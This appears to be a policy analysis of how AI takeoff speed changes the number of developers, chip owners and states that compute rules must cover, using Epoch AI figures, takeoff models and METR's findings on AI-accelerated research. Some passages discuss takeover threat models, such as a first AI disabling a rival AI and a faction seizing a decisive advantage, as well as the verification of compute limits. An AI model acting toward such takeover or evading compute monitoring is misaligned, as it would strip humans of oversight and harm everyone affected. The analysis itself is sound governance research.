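# How takeoff speed changes how many actors AI compute rules must cover

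## Takeoff speed, compute rules and the number of AI developers

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Compute means either the computing power of AI chips or the amount of calculation people do with them. A compute rule is a law, licence, export control or treaty term that applies to someone because of the chips they own, the compute they use or the size of the models they train. Governments can enforce such rules because chips are easier to find than software. A few plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026).

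Takeoff speed affects how many developers and states a compute rule must cover. If takeoff lasts a few months, only one or two laboratories may matter. If it lasts years, many firms and governments may be close behind them, and a rule written for two laboratories may fail to cover most of the actors it needs to bind.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, described takeoff speed as the time between the first AI near human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades. Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that even people who expect a slow takeoff think it would take only a few years to get from automated science to technology that nobody today would recognise.

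The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, including models that their developers have not released. A situation is multipolar when several independent developers or states have AI near the frontier, and unipolar when only one does. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same words for outcomes, which are unipolar if one superintelligent AI shapes the future and multipolar if several do. Five laboratories may enter a takeoff and only one may come out of it in control, so the number of parties that a rule must cover at the start is a poor guide to how many will hold power at the end.

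### Kinds of compute rule

Export controls apply to chips before anyone uses them. A government forbids its companies to sell AI chips to certain buyers or countries without a licence, so sellers must comply with the law, but it affects every buyer abroad. A training compute threshold applies to the training run, the long calculation that produces a model. Developers count the total FLOP in the run (basic arithmetic operations, such as multiplications), and those whose total exceeds a set number must meet requirements such as testing or reporting.

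Many developers rent their chips, so a government can require cloud providers to report customers who use very large amounts of compute. This adds covered parties (those with duties under the rule) that may not build AI themselves. In an audit of compute use, inspectors check what a laboratory's chips are doing, such as how many run AI research and how many serve customers. An audit can detect activity that a training threshold misses, since a laboratory can speed up its research a great deal by running models it has already trained.

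A treaty limit binds states. In the version Barnett describes, states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and move all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. They track the production of new chips and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Each state also lets its rivals verify all this, because no government would comply for long based only on a rival's promise to do the same.

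Who a compute rule covers, what its enforcement requires and what the rule is for all vary with the number of actors. The rule's purpose often determines the other two. A rule meant to give a government early notice of dangerous abilities needs to cover only the first actor to get them, while a rule meant to keep those abilities out of everyone's hands has to cover even the last. Enforcement requires money, inspectors and some degree of access to private or military computing. Even a few laboratories can be subject to several sets of rules at once. For example, a guide for laboratory staff, listed among the *Notes* of the evaluation group METR, covers provisions on frontier developers from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

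### Why a slower takeoff may bring in more developers

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end in a highly multipolar world, because companies that build human-level AI commercially would probably license copies of it for many uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. They also expected a slow takeoff to spread concern about AI much more widely through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change. They gave no figures for these claims. They thought having more actors would keep something closer to the existing balance of power in the short term, but they did not hold that it would clearly be better.

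Tom Davidson modelled AI takeoff in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His compute-centric model treats an AI's capability as depending on the "effective compute" used to train it, which is physical compute multiplied by software quality. Effective compute in the largest training run grows when algorithms improve, chips get cheaper or developers spend more. Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. He calls crossing that gap "takeoff".

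He estimates that with human effort alone, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, so growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years. In a fuller model, where AI takes over part of the research as it improves, this growth takes five years. When he ran that model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years. The growth took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

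In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson says that a faster takeoff gives fewer early demonstrations of what AI can do, so fewer laboratories and governments get involved and imbalances of power arise more easily. His takeoff starts with AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, which he estimates could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Governments and large firms would presumably notice that. They could build data centres and hire research teams if they had three years to respond, but would hardly have time to sign the contracts in three months.

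Davidson's takeoff ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks, which is about where takeoff as Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it begins. His best guess is that AI would then take less than a year to greatly surpass people. His median case is therefore a run-up of about three years followed by a fast takeoff in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's older sense. In that case, most of the time in which newcomers could enter comes before takeoff starts, so a government that wants to know how many laboratories it will face should study the run-up at least as closely as the takeoff itself.

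In his model, a fast takeoff can also concentrate AI development for a reason unrelated to rivals running out of time. Takeoffs of under a year occur largely because developers quickly raise the share of the world's AI chips that they devote to the largest training run. If one run takes a quarter of all the chips, no more than four runs of that size can happen at once.

### How far the compute requirement falls

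To illustrate the catch-up argument, suppose that a capability first needs a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and that training efficiency triples every year. After *t* years, the same capability needs 10²⁷ / 3ᵗ FLOP. After three months, that is about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a quarter less than the original run. After three years, it is about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or one twenty-seventh of the original.

The number of actors with that capability is then the number who can afford the smaller run, which depends on how training budgets are distributed. In a hypothetical case, one laboratory can afford 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two can afford 8 × 10²⁶, five can afford 10²⁶ and fifty can afford 4 × 10²⁵. At the outset, only one laboratory can train the model. Three can do so after three months, and still only three after two years, because the requirement (1.1 × 10²⁶) remains just above what the next five can afford.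 After three years, 58 can. Because the count rises in jumps, a regulator who saw it stay at three for nearly two years might wrongly conclude that it would remain there.

Cheaper chips speed this up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year, on top of a threefold annual gain in efficiency. Together they cut the price of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. A run that cost $1 billion would cost about $710 million after three months and $17 million after three years.

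A threefold yearly rate was close to the consensus for some time, but newer analyses tend to go higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that all fall between about threefold and fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when training after the initial stage is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the least compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages.

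Patel and Han (2026) give a low estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data brought a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year, but the training runs used budgets of 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred million times smaller than the run in the example.

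| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3× | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
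| 60× | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, high end | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

The highest and lowest requirements in the table differ by a factor of 2.3 after three months and 27,000 after three years. So under any of these rates, a takeoff of a few months leaves little room for catching up. The number of actors that a slow takeoff would bring in is far less certain. After three years, only very large companies could afford the run at the low rate, while a great many organisations could afford it at the high rate.

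All of these figures assume that efficiency improves at a steady rate, which is doubtful. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since 2022. They found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss falls with extra compute as well as with better methods, so this doesn't measure efficiency directly, but it is a reason to distrust straight-line extrapolation. AI that does AI research could push the rate up further. If it produced three years of efficiency gains in three months, the requirement would drop to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, but only for developers who had the new methods.

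Followers often catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities using about 3% of the compute. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself prevents followers from distilling it.

Developers with little compute may also gain less from the same discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models now use. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An average yearly rate of algorithmic progress would then overstate the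 smallest developers' gains.

### Access for followers, performance for leaders

An actor that can now train what the leader trained three years ago may still be far from the frontier, because the leader has had the same three years to improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate access to a given level of performance from closeness to the frontier. In their model, hardware determines how much compute a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that compute produces. When either improves, an access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect lets every actor get more performance from the same spending. They illustrate the access effect with an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

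They then follow a hypothetical "Capability X" through three kinds of actor: large investors who push the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little. As efficiency improves in steps, the large investor gets Capability X first, then the companies, and finally the individuals. By then, the large investor can do things the others cannot. In the example with a threefold yearly gain, a follower with 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP can match the original model after three years. The leader's 10²⁷ FLOP can by then do what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ at the start, and the leader still has 27 times as much compute as the follower.

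The number of developers that compute rules must cover depends on what the rules are for. If the purpose is to catch the most dangerous new abilities where they first appear, covering the few largest investors is enough, "at least for a time", according to Pilz and colleagues. If the purpose is to keep Capability X itself from spreading, the rules must cover more developers every year. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, the threshold has to fall with it, from 10²⁷ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years, which brings smaller clusters into scope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the equivalent in hardware: a model that needed 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would need only about 1,000 two years later. A monitoring system must therefore grow or start out large. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible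 if the requirement fell so far that a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The leaders' advantage can shrink on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because further improvement eventually has no value and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues think other forces mostly favor the leaders. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than everyone else. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. These investors have also stopped publishing their methods, which now spread mainly through leaks, departing employees and independent rediscovery. The large exception is when a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) or has them stolen, which gives others the capability at once, whatever it cost to train.

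### Where speed and number come apart

Rising costs can reduce the number of frontier developers during a slow takeoff. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chips that improve 1.3-fold a year offset some of the cost, but a laboratory must still raise its spending nearly fourfold a year to keep its place, or about 57-fold over three years. Few companies can do that, and some that start a slow takeoff at the frontier would probably drop out or merge. The number of firms able to train the newest model may therefore fall over those three years, even as dozens of firms catch up with the leader's old one.

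Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, goes further and disputes that a slow takeoff leads to a multipolar outcome. In a gradual takeoff, he expects small differences in research ability to compound, because a laboratory with slightly better AI uses it to improve its AI slightly faster. In a sudden takeoff, he expects the first laboratory to make the jump to win. He thinks multipolar outcomes come mostly from a third case, in which AI does most AI research but progress still fails to take off, perhaps because there isn't enough compute. He considers that unlikely, since running a model takes much less compute than training it and a laboratory could run a vast number of copies.

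Even at fixed growth rates, the gap between a faster-growing laboratory and its rival widens over time. If two laboratories start level and one improves its software fourfold a year while the other improves threefold, the leader will be 7% ahead after three months and ahead by a factor of 2.4 after three years. The gap will be larger if the lead also raises the leader's growth rate. Extra time therefore hurts rivals in this case, whereas it helps them in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument.

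Which effect is stronger depends on whether a follower's progress comes mainly from its own AI or from what it can learn about the leader's. Secrecy strengthens Larsen's argument, while leaks and published weights weaken it. Compute also matters, because a lead in automated researchers is worth less if research stalls without more chips for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still considers such a stall very plausible, despite evidence that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI.

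More surprisingly, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that takeoff time does not affect the outcome in their simplest model. Two AIs appear one after the other, and the first tries to disable the second. The first can strike once it has completed takeoff and prepared an attack. The second, which starts after a lag, is safe once it has completed takeoff and prepared a defence. They assume that takeoff takes equally long for both, so it cancels out, and a single AI wins whenever the time needed to prepare the attack is shorter than the lag plus the time needed to prepare the defence. With an average lag of 60 time units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability is about 0.3%.

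That result holds only if lag and attack time stay the same when takeoff speeds up, and there is reason to think they would not. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* conjectures that as technology advances faster, the lead a faction needs to take over shrinks in proportion. It estimates that the faction would need a lead of 0.3 to 3 years in a gradual takeoff. Cotra similarly argues that a six-month lead in AI could mean centuries of advantage in weapons if takeoff is fast. If so, speed matters a good deal because it changes how much a lead is worth, regardless of how many laboratories are in the race.

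Compute rules may well have to cover more than one AI developer even in a fast takeoff. If takeoff lasts six months, any laboratory less than six months behind the first can start its own before the first has finished. OpenAI recently published its pretraining loss over time, and Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Loss falls over time in both curves, which is consistent with at least two laboratories advancing together. The curves don't show which company is ahead, because OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Such a scheme would cover very few laboratories, but it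 depends on all of them complying, because any laboratory that ignored a limit would give the others a reason to do the same.

Takeoff speed therefore affects the number of actors but does not determine it. A takeoff lasting months leaves outsiders little time to catch up, but several laboratories may already be at the frontier when it begins. Over a takeoff lasting years, many more developers will probably become able to train models as capable as those the leaders had at the start, though one laboratory may still be alone at the frontier by the end.

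## Who used and owned AI compute at the end of 2025

A compute rule can apply to the developers who use AI chips, the companies that own them or the countries that host them. At the end of 2025, each choice would have covered a different set of parties. Most of the available numbers come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates them because developers rarely disclose which chips they have.

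Epoch AI (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents. A chip's rating is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The TPUv7, a chip Google designed, counts as about 2.3. Two fleets of chips with the same total rating may still do different amounts of useful work, because chips also differ in memory and software.

### The five largest users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers all the compute that five American developers used for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

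| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. It gave that capacity as electrical power, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many chips that power could run by assuming that OpenAI rented the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, is 1.64 million chips, which is close to the power-based estimate.

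The Anthropic figure rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch allowed for a larger error in this figure because OpenAI may be biased. For DeepMind, Epoch started from the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 69% were running, and gave DeepMind 46% of those. That 46% share involves a good deal of guesswork, and Epoch's range for it is 32% to 67%, so DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. Epoch used the same approach for Meta's laboratory and gave it about half of Meta's running chips.

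The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but buyers need weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The five developers' share would be 38% with the one-quarter delay and 51% with the two-quarter delay. Epoch concludes that they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

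Smaller language model developers and companies that run open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) used some of the rest. Other chips ran models for images, video, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, probably used about half of Meta's compute.

Epoch left Chinese developers out of its first release, mainly because it knows the American industry better. It believes the five developers in the table had the most compute in the world, but a Chinese laboratory with much less may still build models close to the frontier. A rule meant to cover every developer near the frontier would have to include more than these five, and compute figures alone wouldn't show which others to add.

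### The five largest owners

Five American companies own most AI chips: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI puts their share at about two-thirds in one summary, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Elsewhere, it gives 71% for the end of 2025, up from 63%.

The 71% figure is the better one. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under unlisted owners. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Removing the double count raises a share of 67.6% to 71% and a share of 60% to 63%, so the correction probably explains the whole difference.

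Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in its own TPU chips. Epoch estimates that Microsoft had about 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle 1 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from this list because they rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A rule for owners outside China with more than 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have covered seven companies: the five on this list, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. The same rule for developers would have covered the five in the table. Only Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would have been covered by both rules, so a rule for both owners and developers would have covered nine companies.

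The choice between owners and developers matters for enforcement because they know and control different things. A cloud company can cut off a customer but may not know what the customer is computing, while a developer knows what it is training but can move to another cloud.

Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch doesn't count these chips as OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI may be unable to switch them to research. It does count similar compute for Anthropic, about a tenth of that company's total, because Anthropic pays for it. A rule that sets a limit per developer would also have to specify which company such compute counts toward, and that choice could put a company over or under the limit.

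The division between renters and owners has also shifted since December 2025, so a list of covered parties drawn up in January 2026 would have been out of date by the summer. Anthropic has placed orders for TPUs worth $21 billion, and Epoch AI expects it to buy the chips directly in 2026. If a planned gigawatt of them arrives, Anthropic will own about 600,000 TPUs, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

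### Smaller clouds, state-backed projects and Chinese firms

The remaining 29% was about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave had about 850,000 of them and SpaceXAI about 550,000. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, and has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. Chinese companies had bought about a million through official channels, less than Anthropic alone was using.

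Nobody seems to have a full breakdown of the remaining H100-equivalents, which number about 3.4 million, or 17% of the world total. Most may belong to smaller neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens. Other owners include research laboratories and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Nvidia also sells to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments promote to strengthen AI at home. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. According to Epoch AI, companies rather than states appear to own most of the projects, so many of the owners are probably neoclouds too.

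Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. By its median estimate, Chinese customers had officially bought 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute since 2022. Most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers or small Asian clouds, so a rule that covered only the largest owners would miss much of this trade.

### Where the chips are

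Counting by country gives the shortest list of actors. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate draws on customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before shipping them. 何 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

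Epoch's ownership data put Chinese companies' share at only about half of that 10%. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, which could add 1.5 to 8 percentage points. The two datasets also cover different periods.

A government's power over chips also depends on whether it hosts them or is home to the company that owns them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes these two connections and warns that neither is enough to establish government control. Switzerland, for example, is home to companies in nine of the supply chain's positions but hosts activity in only one, while Vietnam hosts activity in four and is home to companies in one. For AI chips, the United States leads on both measures. The seven American companies named above own about 78% of the world's AI compute, slightly more than the share located in the United States, which suggests that they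 keep at least some of it abroad. Washington could regulate those chips through their owners, and the host governments could regulate them too.

Inspectors need to know which buildings hold the compute, not just which country it is in. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch was tracking more than 60 very large AI data centres in July 2026, some still under construction. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the compute in use worldwide, so inspectors who visited every one would still miss most of it. Only three of the 60 largest are in China, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

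### Whether two developers could come to use most of it

These shares could change a good deal during a slow takeoff. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

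The fourfold rate comes from OpenAI, whose power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its chips became more efficient. The threefold rate is Epoch's estimate for the world in 2025. Over a six-month takeoff, the two companies' share would rise only from 20% to 23%, so a government could plan around the initial distribution. Over three years, it would rise to 47%, and a rule on these two developers would cover more than twice the share of the world's compute that it did at the start.

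The result depends heavily on how fast the world's total computing power grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the two companies would have 36% of the total after three years. In October 2026, Epoch found that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and the two companies still quadrupled theirs every year, they would have 82% after three years and would need more than all the chips in the world before the end of the fourth year.

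The illustration must break down once the two companies use most of the world's compute, because they can then grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth beyond that point would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. The trend could also end much sooner. It is based on two years of data, long-term contracts already commit much of the remaining compute to other customers, and both companies need fast-growing revenue to pay for more. Google, Meta or the makers of open-weight models could also win back customers.

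Even if two developers came to use most of the world's compute, the number of owners wouldn't have to fall, because the two could keep renting from many cloud providers.

### How many parties a rule would have to name

The table below uses December 2025 figures for owners and developers. The column for countries uses Epoch's totals since 2022, which run into 2026.

| Share of the world's AI compute | Owners | Developers | Host countries |
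|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 (Google, Microsoft, Amazon) | 5 or more | 1 (United States) |
| Three-quarters | 6 (the five largest and CoreWeave) | Unknown | 2 (United States, China) |
| Nearly all | At least dozens | Unknown | Unknown |

The three largest owners had about 55% of AI compute, and the six largest had just over 75%. If those estimates are off by a percentage point or two, it could take seven owners to reach 75%. Developers are harder to count because the five largest accounted for only 38% to 51% of the compute in use, and Epoch has no estimates for the sixth or the tenth. Much of the rest isn't used to develop frontier models, so a rule that applies to developers could miss half of the world's compute and still cover most frontier development.

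The number of owners rises quickly beyond the first three-quarters of AI compute. Adding SpaceXAI and all the Chinese companies that bought chips officially brings the total to about 83%, but Epoch counts the Chinese companies as a single group, and a regulator would have to license each one separately. The remaining 17% belongs to dozens of small cloud companies, an unknown number of other companies and laboratories, and buyers of smuggled chips, who have strong reasons to avoid registering.

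## A fast takeoff on computers already installed

Small cloud providers and smuggled chips matter less if takeoff happens within months, inside one or two laboratories that already have the chips they need. Such a laboratory would use its AI to find better ways of training and running models, so its models would improve without more chips. A government that tracked every chip sale in the world during those months could therefore miss the takeoff.

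### How models improve on the same chips

The most familiar way to get a more capable model from the same chips, running for the same number of weeks, is to find better algorithms or training data.

A laboratory can also train a model further after pretraining, the main run in which it learns to predict text. The usual method is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which rely on this kind of training, made a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

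A trained model usually gives better answers if it can use more computation when answering. It can reason for longer, or make twenty attempts at a problem and keep the best. This takes a lot of computation per answer, but a laboratory can free up chips for its own hardest questions by serving fewer customers.

AI systems can also do the research. They suggest a change to the training method, write the code, run a small test, read the results and decide what to try next. The think tank IFP reports that in one open-ended AI safety project, where each group had five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%.

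The number of AI researchers that can run at once depends on software as well as chips. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (word fragment) it writes, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A tenth of OpenAI's December 2025 fleet, running at a tenth of its peak speed, would write about 87 million tokens a second, enough for 1.7 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. If a better algorithm halved the compute needed per token, the same chips could run 3.5 million copies.

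### Whether the loop speeds up

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson argued that this loop could bring extremely fast progress without additional chips. Much of their argument depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality takes more work than the last. But if AI does the research, each doubling also makes the research workforce twice as productive. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They thought the historical evidence suggested that *r* could well be above 1.

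A fast takeoff on installed computers could be limited by the compute needed for experiments. A million AI systems doing research on a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If compute is fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast.

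Under this formula, with chips fixed, doubling the productivity of AI researchers multiplies the pace of research by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The loop then speeds up progress only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) if the first doubling took three months.

| *r* | Research speeds up as much as software improves | Fixed chips hold research back |
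|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 years | 51 years |
| 1.2 | 19 months | 7 years |
| 2 | 10 months | 26 months |

At *r* = 1.2, accounting for the objection lengthens the takeoff from a year and a half to seven years. The formula may still overstate the pace of progress. If labour and compute are poorer substitutes for each other than the formula implies, progress would hit a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory ran.

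One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, the same chips can run twice as many experiments after each doubling, and the critical value of *r* goes back to 1. This holds for experiments of a fixed difficulty, such as training a small model to a given score, but not if researchers need to test each idea at the scale of the latest model.

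Small experiments sometimes yield methods that work at large scale. Muon, a training method that came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly on eight H100s, has since helped train much larger models such as Kimi K2. But some of the most valuable discoveries, including the transformer, gave much larger gains at large scale than at small, so a laboratory that ran only small tests could overlook them.

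AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments, by choosing better ones or stopping hopeless ones early. Eth and Davidson thought that the shortage of compute for experiments and the time needed to train each new model could both slow the loop, but that neither would clearly stop it. A laboratory that needs three months per training run can finish only two in a six-month takeoff, though it can keep improving its current model with reinforcement learning in the meantime. IFP thinks fully automated research might only keep progress on its present trend.

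### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic invited to study its internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

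METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

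Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

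If the estimate is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If the two had contributed equally and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for software progress, so she squares the range to get a labour speed-up of four to nine times.

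Ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so she thinks the necessary speed-up today may be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. She points out that, by naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

Tadepalli thinks this attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A laboratory whose researchers become *K* times as productive has a strong reason to give them *K* times as much compute for experiments. Greenblatt's formula would then give an acceleration of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, with 55% attributable to AI and 45% to compute. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments.

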